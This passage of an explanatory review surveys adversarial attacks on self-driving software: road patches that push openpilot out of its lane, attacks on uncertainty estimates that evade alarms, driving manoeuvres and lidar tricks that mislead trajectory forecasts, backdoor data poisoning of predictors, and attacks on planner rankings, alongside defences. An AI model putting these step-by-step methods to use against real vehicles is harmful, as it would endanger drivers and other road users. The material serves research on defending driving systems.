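In the simulator, the patch bent both detected lines and the predicted path to the left. It also lowered the confidence in the lines, which made the attack more effective by giving more weight to the predicted path. As a simplified example, suppose the patch shifts the midpoint between the lines by 0.3 metres and the predicted path by 1 metre. If the lines have 90% of the weight, the car aims 0.37 metres to the left. If their weight falls to 30%, it aims 0.79 metres to the left, which is more than the drift of about 0.735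 metres that takes a car out of its lane on a motorway.

Liang and colleagues' simulated car drifted more than a metre, into the opposite lane, and returned to its own lane after passing the patch. It still left its lane when the attacker could alter only 30% of the patch's pixels. At 10% it stayed in its lane but drove less steadily.

Openpilot has changed since then. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.9.7 as an end-to-end design that plans directly from camera images. Chen and colleagues simulated attacks on it by changing the network's outputs by amounts that earlier patches had achieved. Only some patches deceive the network, and these tests measure only what happens when one does. Attacks on steering remained hard to counter, although very alert drivers prevented noticeably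 more accidents. They also found that emergency braking needs its own sensor, because a braking system that relies on the deceived network makes the same errors.

### Uncertainty from noise and from lack of knowledge

Liang and colleagues noticed that confidence in both lane lines fell sharply before the car began to drift. In one run, the drop came about 10 metres before the start of the patch. Confidence stayed roughly stable when there was no patch or the patch was too weak to work. A fall in confidence might therefore serve as an alarm, but the score does not measure how far the detected lines are from the real ones. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence that estimates this error from two kinds of uncertainty.

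Data uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty) comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten mark that could be a 5 or an S. More training data would not settle which it is. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms can't judge whether one is poisonous, but could learn to. For a lane-keeping network, heavy rain over the markings creates data uncertainty, and a type of road missing from the training data creates model uncertainty.

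A network can learn to estimate data uncertainty by predicting a standard deviation σ along with each position μ. For a true position *y*, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term penalises errors, but less so when σ is larger. The first term stops the network from always outputting a large σ. If the prediction is wrong by 0.5 metres, the loss is about 10.2 for a σ of 0.1 metres, −0.2 for 0.5 metres and 0.7 for 2 metres. The loss is lowest when σ matches the network's typical error.

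To estimate model uncertainty, engineers compare several answers to the same input. An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout is cheaper because it needs only one network: the software runs it several times and switches off a random selection of its internal values each time. If *T* runs place a lane point at positions μ₁ to μ_T, with mean μ̄, the estimate is their variance:

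$$\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2$$

The more the predictions differ, the less training seems to have settled the answer. Jiao and colleagues add the variances for data and model uncertainty, so standard deviations of 0.3 metres and 0.4 metres give a total of 0.5 metres. Dropout adds randomness while the car is running, but a trained ensemble does not.

### A fall in confidence as an alarm

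In Jiao and colleagues' design, openpilot's original network drives as long as overall confidence is high. The conference version by Jiao and colleagues calculates this from the confidences in the left line, *l*, and the right line, *r*, as *c* = *l* + *r* − *lr*. This is the chance that at least one line is correct if the two are independent. Two lines at 0.3 each give 0.51. When *c* falls below a threshold, the software changes how it perceives, plans and steers:

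1. A second network estimates the uncertainty. It processes each frame 20 times with a dropout rate of 0.2 and still handles about 20 frames per second.
2. The software stores the outputs from the last seven frames, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence.
3. The planner moves each lane line inwards by its total uncertainty and gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. It then blends the resulting path with openpilot's own, giving openpilot's path the weight *c*.
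4. The controller steers to stay within the narrowed lane and brakes hard if the car is going too fast.

Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two shifted lines usually meet ahead of the car and enclose a roughly triangular area that it can treat as safe.

Jiao and colleagues first tested the defence on recorded motorway images, using a motion model to calculate the path of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The original openpilot drifted more than 1.5 metres, and the defence reduced the drift by about 66.8%. In a closed-loop simulator, they varied the patch's position and the share of its pixels that the attacker could alter. The original system drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to leave the lane. With the defence, it drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91%, and stayed in the lane.

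The stored frames probably help only at the start of an attack. One of the test patches was 96 metres long, which takes nearly five seconds to cross at 20 metres per second, so for most of the crossing every stored frame comes from the attack. The alarm also depends on the attacker's goal. The patches in these tests were designed only to move the car, and Jiao and colleagues did not test one that also kept confidence high.

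### Wrong answers with high confidence

Many attacks lower the network's confidence. If the attacker pushes the decision margin just below zero, the network gives the wrong answer with low confidence. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a driving task, where the perception system's confidence varied erratically as the car approached an altered stop sign and never settled at a high level.

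But the attacker can keep altering the input until the wrong answer has a high score, as with the misread digits in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. Networks can be overconfident even without a perturbation. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows two photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult images, that a standard network misclassified with confidences of 86.9% and 94.95%. A network designed to represent its own uncertainty also misclassified images from the collection, but with confidences of only 32.93% and 3.96%. These lower scores are encouraging for the idea of an alarm, though nobody had altered the photographs to mislead the uncertainty estimate.

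Attackers who target the uncertainty estimate itself can evade a detector that relies on it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an example. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues used the variance between dropout runs to detect altered images, and caught 96% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that reduced the variance as well as changing the network's answer, and it evaded the detector 98% of the time. The attack needed an unusually large perturbation, because the variance first rises as the answer changes and falls only once the runs agree on the new one.

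### Changing the confidence but not the answer

An attacker may not need to make the network give a wrong answer if other software acts on its confidence. Ledda and colleagues describe this kind of attack as a search for a perturbation δ to the input *x*, smaller than ε, that minimises γ·*U*(*x* + δ), where *U* is the network's estimated uncertainty. Setting γ to 1 gives an overconfidence attack, which lowers the uncertainty, and setting it to −1 gives an underconfidence attack, which raises it.

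Dropout's randomness gave little protection in experiments by Ledda and colleagues. The attacker cannot predict which values will drop out, so he averages over many runs, as in expectation over transformations. One of their attacks raises the average probability of whichever class is already most likely, so the runs converge on the same answer and their variance falls. The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 30 dropout runs to design each perturbation and 100 to measure its effect.

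The attacks changed each pixel by at most 8/255 and reduced the variance to around 10⁻⁴ for dropout and 10⁻⁶ for an ensemble of five networks, without lowering accuracy. Ensembles were the least robust of the methods tested, although they are widely considered among the most accurate. A larger ensemble might do better but would take longer to run. The researchers also mixed in and attacked images of unfamiliar classes. Under the stronger attacks, the uncertainty estimates ranked these images as safer than the familiar ones.

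Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, require the predicted label to stay the same. If *k* is that label and *p̂* the network's probabilities, their underconfidence attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\Big[\hat p_k(x+\delta) - \max_{j\neq k}\hat p_j(x+\delta)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(x+\delta)=\hat y(x),\;\; \|\delta\|<\epsilon$$

The quantity in brackets is the decision margin, measured in probabilities. An ordinary attack pushes it below zero, while this one brings it as close to zero as possible without crossing. The overconfidence version minimises 1 − *p̂*ₖ under the same conditions. In the black-box form, the attacker proposes a change, queries the network, and keeps the change only if it moves the confidence in the intended direction without changing the label.

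Obadinma and colleagues measured the damage by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups the *N* predictions into bins *B*ₘ of similar confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

One test used a standard set of German traffic signs. The network classified 97.2% of the signs correctly, with an average confidence of 98.0% and an ECE of 0.019. After the underconfidence attack, its accuracy was still 97.2%, but its average confidence fell to 59.1% and its ECE rose to 0.396. The median attack took 103 queries. The overconfidence attack raised average confidence to 99.8%, which barely affected the ECE because nearly all the answers were right.

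They also combined the two, lowering confidence in correct answers and raising it in wrong ones. In theory, this attack can raise the ECE to 1 − *q*/*K* for a network with accuracy *q* and *K* classes. Each correct answer contributes a gap of up to 1 − 1/*K*, since the leading class can't have a probability below 1/*K*, and each wrong answer contributes a gap of up to 1. With 43 classes of signs, the limit is about 0.98. The attack reached an ECE of 0.419 within the steps the researchers allowed.

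Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For signs that the network recognised with about 90% confidence, an attack needed a median of about 8 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 63 to raise it by as much. But raising it was harder to detect. One detector identified ordinary black-box attacks on the signs with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was 79% for underconfidence attacks and 50.5% for overconfidence attacks, about the same as guessing. For white-box versions, its accuracy was at least 93%.

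These were digital attacks on single images, which are easier than attacks on a moving car. They were also weaker against types of network they weren't designed for. On another set of small photographs, direct attacks on one network reduced its average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5%, but perturbations designed for a different type of network reduced it only to between 73% and 78%.

### What happens in a car that responds to doubt

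Suppose a car continues normally when its network is confident, and brakes or hands control to the driver when it is not. The outcome of an attack then depends on both whether the network's answer is right and how confident the network is after the attack.

| Network's answer | Reported confidence | Car's response | Suitable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | Continues correctly | None |
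| Right | Low | Brakes or hands over needlessly | Underconfidence |
| Wrong | Low | Brakes or hands over, as intended | Ordinary attack |
| Wrong | High | Continues with the error | Attack on both answer and confidence |

Jiao and colleagues showed that their defence can handle the third case. An attacker who wanted to stop the car could aim for the second case instead. He would not have to move the detected lane lines, because lowering the confidence below the threshold is enough to make the controller brake hard. On a busy motorway, the vehicle behind might then hit the car. Raising the threshold would catch more of the attacks that lower the network's confidence only slightly, but it would also make it easier to force the car to brake.

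Another problem with handing over to the driver is that an average driver would react too late, even if the alarm worked perfectly. Chen and colleagues assume an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels 50 metres. A warning 10 metres before the patch comes half a second before the car reaches it, and the patch can then push the car out of its lane in about a second. Drivers might also learn to ignore the warning after repeated false alarms.

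The published confidence attacks do not yet show how often such attacks would work on a road. Ledda et al. and Obadinma et al. attacked image networks that were not running in a car, whereas a lane-keeping network estimates positions over many linked frames. A physical patch would have to control both the lane estimate and the confidence throughout the approach, which is probably harder than controlling just one.

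### Training networks to resist confidence attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against their combined attack. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all the scores by a constant, left the ECE on traffic signs at 0.396 after the attack. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, reduced the ECE to 0.160 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The researchers' own method, compression scaling, reduced the ECE to 0.097 by mapping low confidences to higher ones.

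Compression scaling suits a network that is nearly always right, because most of its low confidence scores under attack are misleading. It works poorly in a car that uses low confidence as an alarm, because it would also raise scores that are low for good reason. The average calibration error can therefore be low even when the car has lost the few warnings that matter most.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training already gives some protection. In a two-class problem, suppose the true probability of one class is *z* and an attacker can shift the network's prediction by β. They calculate that the best prediction for an adversarially trained network is

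$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With *z* = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network outputs 0.82 instead of 0.90. Because the network is underconfident by design, an overconfidence attack has to raise its confidence by more. Underconfidence attacks also become harder. In a two-class problem, uncertainty is greatest at the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach.

They tested the idea on 23 adversarially trained networks, measuring the range of uncertainty that an attacker could produce for each image. On CIFAR-10, where the highest possible uncertainty is about 2.3, the average range varied from 0.335 to 0.920 across the networks, excluding one whose result they considered unreliable. All 23 networks had some adversarial training, so this ranking does not show how much the training contributed. Some also remained easy to mislead about unfamiliar images. One network's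 score for telling new classes from familiar ones fell from 0.840 to 0.348, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The theory covers only two classes, the tests measured only data uncertainty, and the researchers leave driving to future work.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The table gives the calibration errors for each type of training before an attack and after the most damaging of four attacks, none of which changed the predicted labels. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

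| Images and maximum pixel change | Training | Error before attack | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 3.06% | 18.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.69% | 25.59% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Standard | 3.70% | 47.23% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.03% | 13.54% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training greatly limited the damage. On CIFAR-10, it made the calibration error more stable but so large that the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the standard network was under attack. A car that acts on a confidence threshold needs this error to be small as well as stable, because a network whose confidence is always too low would keep triggering the fallback.

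Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, try to correct this tendency. The team, which includes a researcher at the car-parts supplier Continental, searches for slightly altered images on which the network is less confident than it should be. They then train the network on these images and ordinary adversarial examples, aiming to improve both calibration and robustness.

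### Certified calibration

Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger one, so Emde and colleagues looked for a bound on the worst calibration that any perturbation up to a given size could cause. They start from a network with guarantees that, under such perturbations, each image's predicted label will not change and its confidence will stay between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. Randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image, can provide both guarantees.

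The bound follows directly for one measure of calibration, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The worst attack moves the confidence in every right answer to its lower limit and in every wrong answer to its upper limit. Suppose a network gets nine signs right, each with confidence limits of 0.6 and 0.95, and one wrong, with limits of 0.5 and 0.8. The certified Brier score is (9 × 0.4² + 0.8²)/10, or 0.208, and no perturbation of the permitted size can raise the score above that.

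The ECE is harder to bound because a small change can move a prediction into another bin, where it may cancel or add to other errors. Emde and colleagues numerically solve an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the confidence and bin of each prediction. The solver found larger errors than two simpler methods did, but it may still miss the largest one. They therefore call the result an approximate certificate, which is weaker than a proof.

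They also trained networks on perturbations chosen to damage calibration. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the approximate worst-case error from 56.36% to 47.08% for perturbations of total size 1.0 (the square root of the summed squared changes). At a size of 0.05, the error fell only from 10.90% to 9.97%, and on ImageNet the effects were marginal.

Even the larger of these sizes is small compared with the change a road patch can make to its part of the image. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a total change of 1.0 alters each value by less than five of the 256 brightness levels. The certificates also require a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would mean two million network runs per second at openpilot's 20 frames per second. The bound applies to average calibration over a set of images, so it does not guarantee that the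 confidence is right in any single frame.

Some methods give looser guarantees by assuming that perturbations follow a known probability distribution. Yan and Yin note in their review of attacks on driving perception that this assumption often fails in practice. It is especially doubtful under attack, because the attacker chooses the perturbation and has no reason to follow the distribution.

Recent work on driving has also looked for signs of attack other than low confidence. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a small additional network to recognise interference with the camera signal and tests it in closed-loop simulation on end-to-end driving systems. The network detected attacks effectively, but the tests assume, as Jiao and colleagues' did, that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. *AD$^2$* argues that adapting would be difficult because it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic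 signals. That argument does not apply to a patch on the road, which an attacker can take his time optimising on his own copy of the software.

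## Misleading the forecast of what other cars will do

A self-driving car's prediction network forecasts traffic from the recent positions of nearby vehicles. An attacker in one of those vehicles can mislead the forecast by driving slightly differently, without using a sticker or patch.

### From a recent path to several futures

A prediction network predicts a vehicle's path from its recent positions, those of its neighbours and often a map. In a common setup for nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, the network receives four positions half a second apart and predicts the next twelve, which cover six seconds.

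Because a car's past motion rarely determines what it will do next, the network outputs several possible trajectories and a probability for each. A car slowing down near a junction, for example, may turn or stop. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of this output as a mixture of bell curves, each representing one possible trajectory. Some networks draw random samples from this mixture, and the attacker tries to change the mixture itself.

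A single-trajectory planner considers only the most probable predicted future of each road user and replans often in case that prediction is wrong. A contingency planner prepares several plans for different futures that start identically, so the car can wait to see which future is happening. Bouzidi and colleagues tested one planner of each kind in 50 simulated scenes with close interactions, such as merging. Across six learned predictors, the single-trajectory planner caused collisions in 10% to 16% of scenes and the contingency planner in 2% to 8%. The other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react, which may have raised both planners' collision rates.

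The single-trajectory planner drove worst with predictors whose forecasts jumped between behaviours. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that these predictors gave several futures similar probabilities, so that their ranking kept changing. An attacker can cause such a change on purpose, because two futures with similar probabilities have a small decision margin. (The planner's choice of the car's own trajectory is a separate target.)

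### Measuring a wrong forecast

Researchers usually score a forecast by its distance from what happened. If ŷₜ is the predicted position at step *t*, *y*ₜ the real one and *T* the number of steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert$$

A forecast that is wrong by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres at three successive steps has an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 1.5 metres.

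When a network predicts several futures, benchmarks usually score only the one closest to what happened. This avoids penalising the network for predicting other reasonable futures. The best-of-six ADE, for example, is the lowest ADE among six predicted trajectories. *Relative Position Matters* (2025) also uses the miss rate, the share of scenes in which every predicted endpoint is more than 2 metres off.

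### A lane change that never comes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the false cut-in described earlier. The attacker drives beside a self-driving car, stays in his lane and makes small changes to his position and speed.

ADE does not show whether an error points towards the self-driving car or away from it, so they also measured the average error in a chosen direction:

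$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-y_t)\cdot u_t$$

Here *u*ₜ is an arrow of length 1 pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the vehicle's path. To find the most harmful path, they used projected gradient descent, the step-by-step search described earlier, with two limits:

- Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the recorded traffic.
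- No position may move by more than 1 metre. The lanes were about 3.7 metres wide and the cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane would stay in it.

If a change breaks a limit, the program scales the whole change down until it complies.

Zhang and colleagues tested three networks on three datasets. The attack raised ADE by 167% on average, and 62.2% of attacks moved the forecast by more than 1.85 metres, half a lane's width. A black-box version worked about as well, probably because a path has fewer numbers to search over than an image. Paths designed for one network raised the error of another in about 90% of cases, but the error was 15.5% to 64.7% as large as on the original network.

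The attack is harder to sustain than to carry out once. On one dataset, 53.6% of attacks on a single forecast moved it by more than 1.85 metres, but only 22% did so when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. Each position on the attacker's path is part of the input to several forecasts, so the attacker cannot choose the best path for each one separately. An attacker who can learn when to act may not need to mislead every forecast.

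In one scene, altering another car's path by at most 0.5 metres increased the forecast's average leftward error from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The predicted path then crossed the self-driving car's, and the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, required braking at 12 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator. The error was well below 1.85 metres, so a fixed distance doesn't reliably predict when a planner will brake.

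An attacker can also mislead the forecast through the sensors. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how objects placed at chosen spots can distort the lidar's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position, which leads to a wrong forecast of the vehicle's path. The paper's tests included a real car.

### Searching with only yes or no

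In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) assume a decision-based attacker, who submits a path and learns only whether the attack succeeded. A false lane change or turn counts as a success if the forecast is off by more than 2 metres sideways, and false braking or acceleration counts if it is off by more than 3 metres along the road.

These answers divide all possible paths into those that mislead the network and those that do not. The attacker wants the misleading path *X*\* closest to the original path *X*, which lies on or near the boundary between the two groups:

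$$\min_{X^*} D(X,X^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(X^*)=1$$

*D* is the distance between the paths, and *c* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The search works as follows:

1. Try random changes to the original path until one succeeds, even if it is far too large to be realistic.
2. Move the altered path towards the original until it is close to the boundary.
3. Take a random step sideways, at right angles to the line between the two paths, which keeps the distance roughly the same. If the attack now fails, shorten the step by 5% and try again.
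4. Take a step towards the original. If the attack now fails, shorten the step by 10% and try again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the steps towards the original become negligible or the search reaches 1,000 rounds.

The sideways steps matter because the boundary is uneven. A path that cannot move closer to the original from one point on the boundary may be able to move closer from a point further along it.

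In one example, the first successful path differed from the original by 9.48 metres on the researchers' measure. The difference fell to 1.20 metres after 24 queries and 0.29 metres after 2,007. The stated budget was 1,000 queries per scene, but each round needs at least two queries, so a limit of 1,000 rounds would account for the 2,007.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 100 random scenes from nuScenes and 100 from Apolloscape, a dataset of urban traffic. An attack counted as a success only if the path also satisfied a model of how vehicles can move. The table shows the share of attacks on the predicted manoeuvre that succeeded. It also shows the average error before and after separate attacks on accuracy.

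| Network | Dataset | Success in faking a manoeuvre | ADE before | ADE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip++ | nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 m | 8.27 m |
| Grip++ | Apolloscape | 76% | 1.66 m | 4.68 m |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 m | 8.15 m |
| Trajectron++ | Apolloscape | 80% | 1.00 m | 4.23 m |
| Trajectron++ with a map | nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 m | 4.05 m |

Giving the forecasting model a map roughly halved the attacks' success rate. The attacker's driving cannot alter the map's lanes, and those lanes make some false turns implausible. In the attacks on forecast accuracy, the altered paths differed from the originals by 0.12 to 0.45 metres.

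Li and colleagues consider the attack practical because it needs little information. But working out each yes-or-no answer requires both the network's forecast and the vehicle's real future path, and someone outside the car can't see the forecast. An attacker could watch whether the car brakes instead, but each query would then require a separate drive. The method is more plausible for an attacker who owns a copy of the predictor and prepares the path in advance. The tests also didn't include a planner, so they don't show how often a falsely predicted manoeuvre would make a car brake.

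### Altering the future path as well as the past

DTP-Attack keeps the altered path realistic by keeping it close to the original, and checks afterwards whether a vehicle could drive it. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) show why closeness isn't enough to make a path realistic. Their attack changes the vehicle's acceleration and steering and calculates the resulting positions, so a vehicle could follow every path it produces. It can change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² at any moment, and the path's turning radius is never less than 5 metres. A penalty that grows without limit as the displacement approaches 0.9 metres keeps the car in its lane.

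They also constrain what the attacker does after the forecast. Suppose he plans to turn left but wants the network to predict that he won't. If the search alters only his approach, he may end up where he can no longer make the turn. The forecast is then right, although it counts as a large error against the original recording.

Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator, each across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. Unlike Li and colleagues, they had full access to the network. The table shows the results of attacks designed to maximise ADE, averaged over 100 sampled futures per scene.

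| What the attacker alters | ADE | Average acceleration of the altered path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Past positions, within limits taken from the data | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future path constrained | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An acceleration of 53.4 m/s² is more than five times that of gravity. Most of the large errors therefore came from paths no car could drive. The most realistic attack still doubled the error, but an average error of 25 centimetres is unlikely to change many driving plans.

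The third row of figures uses the method of Zhang and colleagues, which this dataset put at a disadvantage. The recordings include collisions, so limits taken from them are loose. The positions were also only 0.1 seconds apart, and at that interval moving a single position by 10 centimetres changes the implied acceleration by 20 m/s². In nuScenes and Apolloscape, where positions are half a second apart, the same move changes it by only 0.8 m/s². The result is a reason to check the earlier paths, but it does not show that all of them were undrivable.

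Schumann and colleagues also tried the opposite deception, hiding a coming collision from the network. In 72% of scenes, the attacker's car hit the self-driving car on its altered path, while the forecast stayed close to the original, harmless one. The forecast covered only 1.2 seconds, so the self-driving car would have had little time to react. But the largest change to the attacker's path before the forecast averaged no more than about 7 centimetres, so the attacker mostly drove normally and then swerved. No forecast based on past movement can rule out such a swerve, so the result reflects the limits of forecasting as well as a weakness in this network.

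### What counts as success when there are several futures

These studies scored different parts of the output. Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues scored only the most probable future, Schumann and colleagues averaged over all the samples, and *STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) scored the best of six.

A best-of-several score can miss a successful attack. In an invented example, a car in the next lane stays there. The network predicts that the car will either stay in its lane, with an ADE of 0.4 metres, or cut in, with an ADE of 2 metres. The attack shifts probability from staying to cutting in but leaves both predicted paths unchanged, so the score, which counts only the lowest ADE, stays at 0.4 metres.

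| | Before | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in lane | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Probability of cutting in | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-two ADE | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| ADE of the most probable future | 0.4 m | 0.4 m | 2.0 m |
| ADE weighted by probability | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 1.36 m |
| Planner that uses the most probable future | Continues | Continues | Brakes |
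| Planner that brakes if cutting in exceeds 0.30 | Continues | Brakes | Brakes |

The best-of-two error is the same in every column because one of the two predicted paths is still nearly right. Under the weak attack, the error of the most probable future also stays the same, even though a cautious planner brakes. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) uses the best-of-several error alongside a probability-weighted error, which does rise. But the weighted error also rises when probability moves to a wrong but harmless future, such as the other car slowing down slightly. For a given planner, the most direct measure is the probability of the future that would make it brake.

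An attacker can also lower the predicted probability of a cut-in that does happen. If the probability drops from 0.35 to 0.25, the cautious planner does not brake, but the best-of-two error stays low because the network still includes the cut-in among its predicted futures.

Best-of-six errors can also be hard to interpret when they do change. On recordings of German roundabouts, the attacks in *STEP* raised the error of a network called AutoBot from 1.6 to about 14.5 metres. The error was almost the same whether the attacker could alter the path by 0.25 metres or 1 metre, and whether he designed the attack for AutoBot or another network. This suggests that AutoBot was reacting less to the attack itself than to something all the altered paths shared, perhaps the smoothing applied to them. The error of another network, ADAPT, rose by only about a third.

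*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) covers 17 papers, most of which use ADE and FDE, and concludes that such measures are not enough to show how an attack affects a car. Even without an attacker, they are weak guides to driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues found that a more accurate predictor did not always lead to better driving, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that planners' ADE and FDE do not reliably correlate with closed-loop driving scores.

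### Poisoned training data

An attacker can trigger a backdoor in a prediction network by driving a particular manoeuvre. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, 2023) planted such a backdoor in AutoBot by altering as little as 5% of its training scenes, with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. The most practical trigger combined a position with a manoeuvre, such as braking, and it worked even when the attacker drove behind the vehicle whose path the network was predicting. Position alone worked poorly, because ordinary traffic often puts a car in the same place. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) uses a rare but drivable path as the trigger. The attacker, who does not need access to the victim's network, bends the lanes in the altered scenes so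 that the false future looks correct. *BadDreamer* (2026) extends the idea to networks that predict future video. A delivery rider in yellow appears in the first frames of the altered clips but not in the later ones, so the network learns to predict a clear road when it detects him. Messaoud and colleagues found that grouping similar training scenes could greatly reduce the number that people have to inspect for poisoned examples.

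### The cost of robust training

Zhang and colleagues trained predictors on randomly altered paths and smoothed the paths during both training and use. This reduced the error under attack by 26%, even though the attacker knew about the defence, but raised the error on normal paths by 11%. In the false lane-change scene, the braking fell from 12 to 6 m/s². Smoothing without retraining reduced the error under attack by only 13% and raised the error on normal paths by 28%. Smoothing only suspicious paths limited the increase on normal paths to 6%, but the detector flagged 27% of normal paths as attacks.

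Adversarial training gave a better trade-off in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022). For one network, average displacement error (ADE) under attack fell from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, while the error without an attack rose only from 1.86 to 1.91 metres. With a planner attached, attacks led to ten collisions with the original network and none with the retrained one. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (2022) also reports a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy, which its method limits by mixing attacked and normal scenes during training.

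The defence's effect on ordinary accuracy can vary greatly between networks. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) averaged the forecasts for 20 noisy copies of each path. On the roundabout recordings, one version of this defence slightly improved ADAPT's ordinary accuracy. For Trajectron++, the best version without retraining reduced the average displacement error (ADE) under the weakest attack from 4.989 to 1.405 metres but nearly tripled ordinary ADE, from 0.116 to 0.341 metres. Training with noise on the acceleration and steering reduced ADE under attack further, to 0.487 metres, with an ordinary ADE of 0.376 metres. Averaging is also risky when a network predicts several futures, because if some noisy copies lead to a forecast of passing an obstacle on the left and others on the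 right, the average path may run straight into it.

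## Changing which trajectory a planner ranks first

A wrong forecast of another vehicle matters only if it changes the self-driving car's own plan, and an attacker can also target that plan directly. If the planner ranks candidate trajectories, an attacker who can alter the camera images may be able to move an unsafe one to the top of the list. In *Off the Rails*, published in June 2026, Bouzidi and colleagues tried this on four planners with an attack they call DERAIL. (Halima Bouzidi led this study. A different Bouzidi led *Closing the Loop*, the comparison of planners described earlier.)

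### From camera images to a ranked list

All four planners follow the same steps:

1. An encoder network converts images from the left, front and right cameras into features laid out as a bird's-eye view.
2. The software assembles a set of candidate trajectories for the next few seconds.
3. One or more networks use the features to score each candidate.
4. The software selects the candidate with the highest score.
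5. The planner returns that trajectory without checking it against the road or the surrounding traffic.

A separate safety filter could still reject an unsafe plan, but none of the four planners includes one.

The planner in *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from 20 typical trajectories, called anchors, which come from grouping the trajectories in the training data. It adds a little random noise to each anchor. A network then removes the noise in two steps, which adapts the trajectory to the scene, and scores the result. *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025) interprets the score as the probability of choosing the manoeuvre that the anchor represents, such as going straight or turning right. Training adjusts only the candidate closest to the human driver's path to match that path, and merely lowers the scores of the others. According to *DiffusionDriveV2*, the planner therefore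 generates poor trajectories alongside good ones. This helps an attacker, because unsafe trajectories are already among the candidates and only their low scores keep the car from following them.

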